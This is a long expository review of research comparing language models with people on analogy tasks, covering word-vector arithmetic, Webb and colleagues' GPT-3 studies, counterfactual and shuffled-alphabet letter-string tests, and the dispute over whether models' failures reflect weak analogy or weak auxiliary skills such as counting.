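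Text written under a persona can also reveal which model wrote it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulations of a social network whose users were all language models. Each user received a persona based on a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A classifier identified the underlying model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The personas clearly had an effect, since there were many more personas than models and 33% is 14 times chance. But the model had more influence on how others responded. In networks with four different models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%.

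In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 short stories and scripts a little past the halfway point and had six language models each continue all 40 by playing the characters. In interviews during these replays, the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits matched their personas well. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, with no general decline over time.

Even so, the stories became flatter and colder under all six models, and their conflicts stayed unresolved. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, while only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that would save her cousin, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses it.

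To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues removed the persona at each decision, keeping the character's name, location and memories, and recorded what the model did. This default action already suited the persona at about three quarters of the decisions. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted, in a way that suited the persona, at only 7–18% of decisions, depending on the model. When the default action didn't suit the persona, it was more often too cautious than too forceful.

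High scores for staying in character can be misleading because most personas describe what the model would have done anyway. The shared drift is weaker evidence about the models themselves, since the same supporting software ran all 240 replays and another language model scored them, and either could have contributed to the drift. The comparison at individual decisions is stronger because only the persona changed. All six models were post-trained chatbots, so the experiment can't show whether their caution comes from pretraining or later training.

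### Inference from scattered training data

A model can also infer a hidden fact during training from clues in many separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, each given a code name such as "City 50337". Each city had about 5,000 statements, which gave the distance or direction between it and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement revealed which city a code name stood for.

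The researchers then asked which city "City 50337" was, without putting any distances in the prompt. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved would have been right about 20% of the time. In related tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could state how biased the coin was, and models trained on inputs and outputs could often write the function connecting them. But the ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions.

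GPT-3.5 did much worse when the clues were in the prompt instead of the fine-tuning data. With up to 200 distance statements as context, it essentially failed to identify the cities, and 200 statements helped little more than 10. This comparison favours fine-tuning, which used about 25 times as many statements per city. GPT-3.5 also had to answer without writing out its reasoning, although most people would want to use a map and paper to estimate a location from distances.

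What a model infers during training is stored in its weights and available in every later conversation, while what it infers from a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. Author identification probably uses both, since the model learns about a person's interests and habits in training and then recognises them in a new text. The distinction also makes context inference harder to test, because even if researchers remove every document that states the answer, a model may have already worked it out during training from the documents that remain.

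## Analogy tests that compare language models with people

For decades, psychologists have used analogy questions to study people, so researchers can give the same questions to a language model and compare the scores. These comparisons began before chatbots, with programs that represented each word as a list of numbers.

### From word arithmetic to the SAT

In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people store concepts as points in a mental space, where the relation between two concepts is the step from one point to the other. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", a person would take the step from man to woman and repeat it from king, so that the four words form a parallelogram. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the idea returned in 2013 with word2vec, a program that learns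 a position for each word from large amounts of text.

Suppose that positions have only two coordinates, one for royalty and one for gender, with man at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1), king at (5, 0) and queen at (5, 1). Then

king − man + woman = (5, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (5, 1)

which is queen. Real word positions have hundreds of coordinates and the sum rarely lands exactly on a word, so the software returns the nearest one. According to *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016), this method found the right fourth word more than half the time on a set of tens of thousands of analogies. About half of that set tested grammar, by pairing different forms of the same word.

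The arithmetic contributed less than it seemed to. Researchers usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the word nearest to the sum is often one of them, such as king. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), Tal Linzen compared the method with cruder ones. One ignores man and woman and returns the nearest neighbour of king. Another reverses the arithmetic, subtracting woman and adding man. In the example above, both still give queen if no other royal word is close by, because the difference between man and woman is small and queen is already next to king.

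Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that parallelograms matched people's judgments for some relations better than for others. They also saw a deeper problem with the geometry. For example, the distance between two points is the same in both directions, whereas people's judgments of similarity can depend on the order. People also take shortcuts when completing analogies. In a later study by the same three researchers, an answer's similarity to the third word of the analogy predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

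The SAT, an exam for admission to US colleges, used to include analogy questions in which students were given a pair of words and chose which of five other pairs was related in the same way. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 374 of these questions to GPT-3. It scored above the estimated average for high-school students who take the exam. The questions were not public, but some researchers had copies, which could have ended up in GPT-3's training data. Webb and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none.

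### GPT-3 against undergraduates

The SAT questions were a small part of that study, whose final version appeared in 2023. Webb and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code, sample responses and people's ratings of its answers. They compared it with people on four kinds of analogy.

| Test | People | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
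| Digit Matrices | 40 UCLA undergraduates | Odds ratio 1.88 when writing an answer, 6.27 when choosing one |
| Letter strings | 57 UCLA undergraduates | Odds ratio 1.76 |
| Four-term verbal analogies | Participants in earlier studies, and SAT takers | Level or ahead on three question sets, slightly behind on one |
| Story analogies | 54 UCLA undergraduates | Odds ratio 0.37 |

The odds ratio is GPT-3's odds of a correct answer divided by the students' odds, so a value above 1 means GPT-3 did better. If the students got half the questions right, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean GPT-3 got 65% right, and 6.27 would mean it got 86% right. If they got 80% right, 0.37 would mean GPT-3 got 60% right. These ratios compare GPT-3 with the students' average, and some students beat it on the matrices, including one who solved every problem.

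Digit Matrices are a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. This matrix uses the same two rules as one of the study's examples, with different digits:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 4 | 5 9 | 9 2 |
| 7 9 | 4 2 | 8 4 |
| 6 2 | 3 4 | ? |

The left digits fall by one from each row to the next. The first column has 8, 7, 6 and the second has 5, 4, 3, so the third, which starts with 9 and 8, must continue with 7. The right digits in each row are 2, 4 and 9 in some order. The last row already has 2 and 4, which leaves 9, so the answer is "7 9". Other matrices use logical rules, such as one where the third cell of each row contains the digits that appear in exactly one of the first two cells.

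The students had instructions and a solved example, while GPT-3 received only the matrix, typed out with each cell in brackets, and had to continue the text after the last opening bracket. Webb and colleagues had invented the format for this study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. But because the matrix used digits, GPT-3 did not have to identify shapes, sizes and colours, which is part of the original test.

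The letter strings were new puzzles in the style of Copycat's. Harder ones had up to three complications, such as doubling every letter or reversing the order, which call for the slippages that interested Hofstadter and Mitchell. GPT-3's lead over the students came mainly from puzzles with no complications, which required the least rebuilding of the relation. Each added complication reduced GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' odds by about a third.

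GPT-3 also did well when the target was a series of words. If abc changes to abd, "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3's scores dropped when Webb and colleagues removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote each puzzle as a sentence, but stayed within the students' normal range. A separate dispute concerns shuffled alphabets. Webb (2025) reports that models can handle them if they can write and run code.

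The verbal analogies took the form "vegetable is to cabbage as insect is to what?", with the options "beetle" and "frog". A solver could get this right without the first pair, because a beetle is an insect and a frog is not. A better test is "love is to hate as rich is to what?", with the options "poor" and "wealthy". Both are closely related to "rich", so the solver needs to notice that love and hate are opposites. On one set of 120 questions, GPT-3 did better when the two pairs had related meanings, and so did people.

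Different kinds of training seem to have helped with different tests. An earlier version of GPT-3, with extra training on code but none on following instructions, did well on matrices and letter strings but was close to chance on verbal analogies. The original GPT-3, trained mostly on web text, did fairly well on verbal analogies. Webb and colleagues suggest that regular strings of symbols resemble code. If so, familiarity with similar material can still help a model solve puzzles in a new format.

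### Similar patterns of errors

Webb and colleagues also argued that the problems that were hard for people were also hard for GPT-3. They sorted the matrices into 32 types and the letter-string puzzles into 41, then compared GPT-3's accuracy on each type with the students'. The correlation was 0.39 for matrices and 0.70 for letter strings. Squaring these correlations shows that the students' accuracy accounts for about 15% of the variation in GPT-3's accuracy on matrices and 49% on letter strings. Few students attempted some types of letter-string puzzle, and the resulting noise probably lowers the letter-string correlation.

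The model and people both had more trouble with problems that had more distinct rules, with rules about increasing or decreasing numbers, and with logic problems in which matching digits appeared in different positions. These patterns also matched what was already known about human reasoning, and Webb and colleagues took them as signs of a human-like process of mapping one case onto another.

The correlations alone do not support that conclusion. Whatever method a solver uses, it has more chances to make a mistake on a problem with three rules than on a problem with one. A program that applied each rule correctly 80% of the time would get 80% of one-rule problems right, 64% of two-rule problems and 51% of three-rule problems. Its scores would correlate with people's even if it worked nothing like a person. The correlations also reflect only how often GPT-3 and the students were wrong, not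 which wrong answers they gave.

The effects also differed a lot in size. Moving the matching digits in logic problems multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. A solver that started at 90% would fall to 82% with the students' ratio and to 35% with GPT-3's. People seem to have coped with the scrambled positions in a way that GPT-3 could not.

A second experiment, with 47 other students, gives better evidence that GPT-3 resembles people. The students and GPT-3 both received the matrices in order of difficulty, and practice on the simple problems helped both with the complex ones. But both did worse on rules about increasing or decreasing numbers if they had just solved problems where each row contained the same three digits, probably because they kept looking for the old rule. This shared mistake is harder to explain by difficulty alone. However, it would also be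 expected from a model that uses earlier problems to infer the current task, as in the Bayesian account, so it isn't necessarily evidence of human-style mapping.

### Stories and practical problems

The students did better than GPT-3 on stories, which came from earlier work by Gentner and others. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then chooses which of two other stories is the better analogy. In both, a country called Zerdia makes advanced computers, supplies them to a hostile neighbour and receives a promise of peace. In the correct one, the neighbour's attack fails, Zerdia offers the computers and the promise follows. In the other, Zerdia sells the computers first, and the neighbour later attacks with missiles that those computers guide. The two stories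 share most of their events, but only the correct one has the same causes and effects as the hawk story.

In half of the comparisons, the new stories also had characters like those in the original, such as an eagle and a sportsman. Fifteen of the 54 students chose correctly every time. GPT-3 chose the right story more often than chance when the characters were similar, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from guessing when they were different, as in the Zerdia stories. Gentner's structure-mapping theory would predict this difference for a solver that relies too much on surface resemblance. GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the characters were similar and did better than chance when they were not, so part of this gap closed within a few months. However, the test used only 18 original stories.

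Webb and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to destroy it will damage healthy tissue. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Given only this problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was first given a story about a general who splits his army to approach a fortress along several roads, it found the intended solution and could identify which parts of the stories matched. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, GPT-3 missed the connection until it was given a hint to consider the earlier stories, and people often need the same hint.

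These were single conversations, so they do not show how often GPT-3 would succeed. It could also name the journal and year of the original study, although it did equally well with less famous stories. GPT-3 failed a task designed for children, who had to use objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane to move gumballs into a bowl out of reach. It matched the elements of this problem with those of a story about a genie moving jewels, but mostly proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor grasp of physics rather than a problem with analogy. However, the children had the advantage of handling the real objects.

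As in few-shot prompts, the source of the analogy was always in the input, so none of these tests involved retrieval from memory. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and also describe the model's ability as parasitic on human intelligence. Human writing is full of analogies, and a model that learns to predict it may pick up the skill without being able to develop it on its own.

### A replication with another model

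*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives* (De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated three of the four tests with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are publicly available. The study used the original matrices and letter strings, and added more stories to increase that test's statistical power. The effects on matrices and stories were in the same direction as the original ones and were again statistically significant. Mixtral did not beat the human baseline on letter strings.

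A model from another developer showed the same strength on matrices, so GPT-3's result is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training. The lead on letter strings is less secure. Another model did not reproduce it, which is not very surprising because the lead had depended mostly on the easiest puzzles and partly on their format.

### Which gaps have closed

Language models have most clearly caught up with people on four-term analogies. Liu and colleagues gave 846 of these analogies to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the models' answers with those people had given in an earlier study. They recruited another 390 people as raters, and those who passed attention checks rated on a seven-point scale how well each answer preserved the relation. Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, but the largest lead, GPT-5-mini's, was only 0.18 points.

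The models' lead came from people's weaker answers. The most common answer to each question made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only these most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse. Some of the models' consistency came from a setting, used on the four open models, that excluded unlikely words. Still, models sometimes gave excellent answers that no person had given. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave the models' "shock" 6.38 and people's best answer, "chaos", 5.62.

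Liu and colleagues see such answers as a sign that the models were not just copying from their training data. That doesn't follow, because an answer missing from one experiment can still be common in web text. Their results on the parallelogram are more informative. Similarity to the third word again predicted the full range of answers from people and models better than the parallelogram did. But the raters preferred answers that formed a better parallelogram, and that preference helped explain the models' lead. The parallelogram model may therefore describe what makes an analogy good, but not how people or language models come up with one.

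Models have also improved on story analogies, but the evidence comparing them with people is less complete. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) lists scores on AnaloBench, a set of story analogies of different lengths. People scored 96% and GPT-4o 89% on one-sentence stories, compared with 73% and 61% on 30-sentence stories. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures do not show how the best current models would do.

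Earlier models struggled when an analogy was not visible on the surface. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on stories whose surface and deeper meaning can conflict. Crowdworkers wrote each story to illustrate a proverb, such as "Slow and steady wins the race", and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Some wrong options resemble the original story in setting or characters but have a different message.

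McGovern and colleagues found the usual format, with one right and one wrong option, too easy, so they gave each model 20 candidate stories to score. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored an analogous story higher than a non-analogous one about 89% of the time, while two small Llama models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models' success shows that they were not simply matching characters and settings. However, they might have recognised a familiar proverb in each story, which is easier than mapping one plot onto another. McGovern and colleagues report no human scores, so the test doesn't show whether the models do as well as people.

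Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues invented puzzles that connect words with symbols in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024). In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to find the symbols for "oval". The answer is c c, because a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. In another, the number of symbols after an animal's name is its number of legs, and the type of symbol depends on whether it is a mammal. The solver has to work out which facts about an animal matter. Copycat could not attempt this puzzle because it has information only about letters.

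The study compared 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, with several models, of which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B were the best. None of these three was significantly worse than people on the basic version of the shape puzzle, but their odds of giving the expected answer were only about half of people's. Only 18 people were tested in that condition, too few to rule out a real difference. On the animal puzzles, the best model at least matched people throughout, and it beat them on the versions with two rules, which people found hardest.

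Changes to the shape puzzles affected people and models differently. Listing the same examples in another order lowered all three models' scores but not people's. Replacing the shapes with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "fireplace", left a simple pattern in the symbols. People's scores then fell by about 15 percentage points, while those of Claude 3 and GPT-4 fell by 40 to 60. Yet both models could complete the symbols when there were no words. The models seem to have treated meaningless words as clues to the task. People did the same when only the last word was out of place, but they were better at ignoring the words when all of them were unrelated. Musker and colleagues therefore suggest that language models show one possible way to make analogies, but probably not the way people do. Since these models date from 2023 and 2024, it is unclear whether newer models still differ from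 people in these ways.

A very large gap remains on *ARCANA* (2026), a set of puzzles about operations such as cutting solid objects and using pulleys. People averaged 69% and 58% on two measures, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 2%. The scores are not directly comparable, because they counted one attempt for people and twelve for models, but extra attempts would normally help the models, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. More capable models have appeared since Opus 4.5. The result fits GPT-3's trouble with the gumballs and suggests that progress on verbal analogies does not necessarily carry over to physical ones.

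### Analogy as leaning on stored examples

Linguists also use "analogy" to mean forming a new word on the pattern of familiar ones. For example, a speaker can turn the made-up adjective "friquish" into the noun "friquishness" by following "selfish" and "selfishness". In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models do this with a rule or by comparison with stored words. The study later appeared in the journal PNAS.

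They used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, because its training data are public. They could therefore confirm that the data contained none of their 200 made-up adjectives or the nouns formed from them. For each adjective, they checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun ending in -ity or the one ending in -ness. They then compared its choices with those of two simpler programs trained on word pairs from the same data. One extracts rules, such as "after -ish, add -ness". The other stores all the examples and picks the ending whose examples are most similar to the new word.

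Both programs gave the same answers for regular adjectives, because words in -able nearly always take -ity and words in -ish take -ness, so these adjectives could not separate the two explanations. Adjectives in -ive and -ous vary more. For the made-up "pepulative", the rule program chose -ity, because most words in -tive take it. But for "manipulative", one of its close neighbours, the training data contain "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J chose -ness for "pepulative", as did the example program when it counted every occurrence of a word.

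This version of the example program agreed with GPT-J on 70% of all the made-up words in -ous, compared with 66% for the better rule program. For words in -ive, the figures were 69% and 66%, and that difference was not statistically significant. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither program describes GPT-J especially well.

Word frequency provides stronger evidence. Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J on nearly 49,000 real adjectives, and it preferred the more common noun about 90% of the time. It was also more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even for endings with almost no exceptions. If it were applying a pure rule, it would be equally confident about "selfishness" and a rare noun in -ishness. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rules here at all, but the evidence is less decisive, because a network that had learned a rule and also memorised common words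 would show a similar pattern.

Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns, and GPT-J agreed with the majority less often than any of the simple programs did. For words ending in -ive, the best program matched people's choice 76% of the time, GPT-J 63% and GPT-4 44%. For words ending in -ous, the figures were 64%, 50% and 40%. The title of the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, suggests a closer resemblance to people than these figures show.

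An example program that counted each different word once, however often it occurred, matched people best. People seem to generalise from their vocabulary, whereas GPT-J and GPT-4 generalise from every occurrence of every word. People also find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. GPT-J instead gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words.

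This kind of analogy is close to approximate retrieval, since the model adapts similar material from its training data. It also shows that retrieval can produce correct new words. "Friquish" and "selfish" share an ending as well as a relation, so the example lies near the literal-similarity end of Gentner's continuum, far from the analogy between the hawk and the computers. The study does not show that models solve story analogies in the same way.

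## Analogy problems altered to differ from the training data

GPT-3 outperformed undergraduates on letter-string analogies, but it may have relied on approximate retrieval, since many web pages discuss such puzzles. To test this, researchers have altered the puzzles to look unlike common training data while keeping the underlying relation the same.

### Changing one convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) called problems like these counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function f<sub>w</sub> that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conventions w. For addition, w includes the number base. In base ten, 35 + 46 is 81. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 82. The procedure is the same in both bases. Someone who knows it should get both sums right, while someone who has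 only memorised sums in base ten will get the base-nine sum wrong.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model did not apply the new convention. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, much easier questions under the same convention, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (20).

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks, including programming, addition in bases other than ten, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitar chords on retuned strings. Accuracy was consistently lower on the altered versions, sometimes falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but on most tasks it stayed above chance. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered addition but didn't close it. The models also added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer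 to ten but rarer in text. But models that were good at the ordinary version of a task were usually good at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite, to different degrees in different tasks.

However, the altered version may be harder for everyone. Base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit. A model's drop in accuracy is therefore informative mainly when people's accuracy drops less after the same change. The letter-string studies allow this comparison, whereas Wu and colleagues only hypothesise that people would adapt if they had enough time.

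### One shuffled alphabet, step by step

A solver receives this made-up alphabet (the gaps only make it easier to read):

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

If bfzt changes to bfzn, what does pdic change to? To answer, the solver has to:

1. Use the listed order and set aside the ordinary one.
2. Compare bfzt with bfzn and notice that only the last letter changed, from t to n.
3. Find t and n in the list and see that n comes straight after t.
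4. Describe the change in a way that fits other strings, as "replace the last letter by the next one in the list".
5. Match the t at the end of bfzt with the c at the end of pdic.
6. Find c in the list, read off the next letter, s, and write pdis.

Some wrong answers show what mistake the solver made. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet writes pdid, because d normally follows c. One who reads the change as "replace the last letter by n" writes pdin. In a harder version, bfzt changes to bfzj, which skips a letter, so the solver has to move two letters ahead to get the correct answer, pdie.

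The puzzle requires looking up letters in a list, but the analogy itself is finding the relation and applying it to a new case. Much of the dispute is about whether models fail at the lookup or at the analogy.

### Shuffled letters and unfamiliar symbols

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used that shuffled alphabet to challenge the original results of Webb and colleagues. They gave 50 puzzles of each of six types to GPT-3 and 18 puzzles to each of 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington. One set of puzzles was in the original form, another skipped letters in the ordinary alphabet, and a third skipped letters in the shuffled one. The students did about equally well on all three sets. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types when the puzzles skipped letters in the shuffled alphabet. Webb had expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people as well.

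GPT-3 still did well on the other two types, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West take this as a sign that it could process the new alphabet. The deletion result is doubtful evidence for that, since a solver can remove a repeated letter without knowing any alphabet.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each amount, and also made two alphabets out of symbols. They tested 136 people and three models on puzzles without complications such as doubled letters or reversed strings. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell on the shuffled alphabets and fell again, sharply, on the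 symbols.

Each model also had to name the letter before or after a given one, though GPT-3 did only the "after" questions. When shuffling had affected the letters in question, GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time. At 93% accuracy, GPT-4 would solve about 86% of puzzles that needed two such lookups if it made no other errors, far above its actual score. The other models were less reliable. GPT-3.5 found the preceding letter only 49% of the time in alphabets with two letters out of place, so some of its failures could come from misreading the list.

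GPT-4 also did worse than people on problems that used the ordinary alphabet, and worse overall than the older GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell suspect that training the later models to chat weakened their ability to continue patterns.

They then sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. About 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as the literal one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, as we would expect if they relied on approximate retrieval, but few people made that mistake.

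In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people and added puzzles with up to three complications. These are the average scores across alphabets:

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
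| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

GPT-3's score for one complication leaves out the symbol puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the others in that row. Nobody attempted symbol puzzles with two or three complications.

People's accuracy dropped substantially when a puzzle combined symbols with one complication. With three complications, both people and models did badly whatever the alphabet, so their accuracy had little room to drop further. The gap between people and models is therefore clearest on the simplest puzzles, which require reliable lookup but none of the slippages that interested Hofstadter and Mitchell.

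### Moved blanks, answer order and paraphrase

The follow-up also altered the Digit Matrices. In the original test, the missing cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. The 301 people in this experiment each solved ten matrices.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
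| Symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% | 48% |

The models did almost as well when symbols replaced the digits, which counts against the idea that they had memorised number patterns. The symbol version left out rules about rising or falling numbers, because the symbols had no order. But the models did worse when the blank was not in its usual place. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it had not misread the format. GPT-3.5 could locate it in only six.

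This may be because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text. If the rows are 2 2 2, then 5 _ 5, then 6 6 6, the model answers only after reading the last row, so it must go back to the second. The rule is equally easy to see wherever the blank is, so GPT-4's ability seems to have been partly tied to continuing a pattern.

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the order of the answers in the story analogies. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. This order bias is a weakness, although GPT-4's average of 86% was still higher than people's.

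They also noticed that the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence. In one original, a mule finds some pears that he thinks are rotten, decides to get some to check, and can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl finds some records that she thinks are bad, decides to buy them to check, and can't afford them. A solver could pick this story by matching sentence structure, without comparing causes and effects.

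After Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and human accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was five answers out of 36, too few to show that it depended on the clue more than people did.

### Whether counting explains the failures

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that the solver must turn letters into positions in the list, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to GPT-4 and to two groups of almost 100 people. One group solved puzzles that moved a letter by one place, and the other solved puzzles that skipped a letter.

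GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from running code. Reasoning in words before answering helped a little, but left GPT-4 well below people. Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the interval, from −2 to 2, between two letters in the shuffled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time. They conclude that GPT-4 could make the analogy but lacked an auxiliary skill.

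In the worked example, GPT-4's code would replace each letter with its position:

6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10

21 22 23 24 → ?

The answer is 21 22 23 25, which the code turns back into pdis.

Lewis and Mitchell object that the solver doesn't need these numbers. It only has to see that n follows t and find what follows c. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter strings. The objection is convincing for puzzles that move a letter by one place, especially since GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter. It is weaker for puzzles that skip a letter. Webb and colleagues' human participants did significantly worse on those, so counting to two seems to make the puzzles harder for people as well. Hodel and West, by contrast, found steady scores.

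GPT-4's 10.8% is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect lookups. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-4 and different tasks. Lewis and Mitchell gave the model a letter and asked for the next one, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how they were related. Finding how t and n are related is part of the analogy itself. If GPT-4 could produce the next letter but not recognise it as the next letter, it had trouble with more than an auxiliary skill. But stating an interval as a number may be harder than noticing that one letter follows another.

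Converting letters to numbers leaves a very easy analogy to solve. Counting sequences are very common in text, so the conversion removes the unfamiliarity that the shuffled alphabet was meant to create. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar case in music, where a model asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key could recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it. They point out that relying on this method may itself be a sign that the model has overfitted to the usual key.

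Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. This is a fair defence of the whole system, which solved an unfamiliar problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the language model can apply a relation directly to unfamiliar material. In their follow-up, Lewis and Mitchell report that code also helped less with sorting letters and repairing a broken sequence, where turning the puzzle into a number pattern is less useful. They add that Webb and colleagues did not test code on the symbol alphabets.

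The reply's comparison of errors adds little. Webb and colleagues report that 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% for people. But the human figure comes from Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who solved different puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found 22% for GPT-4 without code, and an earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), gives 46% for GPT-4 with code.

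According to that version, the researchers hand-scored the answers from GPT-4 with code on only 120 puzzles and generated a new answer whenever GPT-4 refused to give one. With so few puzzles, chance could move a score by up to about nine percentage points either way. GPT-4 with code may therefore have been somewhat better or worse than people, but chance can't explain its large improvement over GPT-4 alone.

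A more recent experiment with the ordinary alphabet supports the distinction between analogy and auxiliary skills. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on three-letter strings in which either the last letter moved forward by one or the first letter moved back by one. After two examples of the backward rule, a Gemma model always left the last letter unchanged, as it should, but got the new first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It had apparently identified which rule applied, since it changed only the first letter, but it often could not work out which letter comes before another.

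### Children, adults and three alphabets

In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Claire Stevenson and colleagues used much simpler puzzles. Most strings had two letters, and the rules were ones children should know, such as moving to the next letter or repeating a letter. Each person and model saw the alphabet before solving the puzzles.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
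|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 percentage points higher than the children in the Latin alphabet and 19 points lower with symbols. The children did no worse with an unfamiliar alphabet, although they were not better at these puzzles in general. Practice may have hidden a small drop in their scores, because each alphabet used the same five puzzles. The models could also have benefited from practice, since their earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt.

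Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so an inability to look up symbols doesn't explain its failures. It may explain those of Llama-3.1, which did badly with symbols on both tests. Webb and colleagues' argument about auxiliary skills could therefore apply to Llama-3.1 but not to Claude 3.5.

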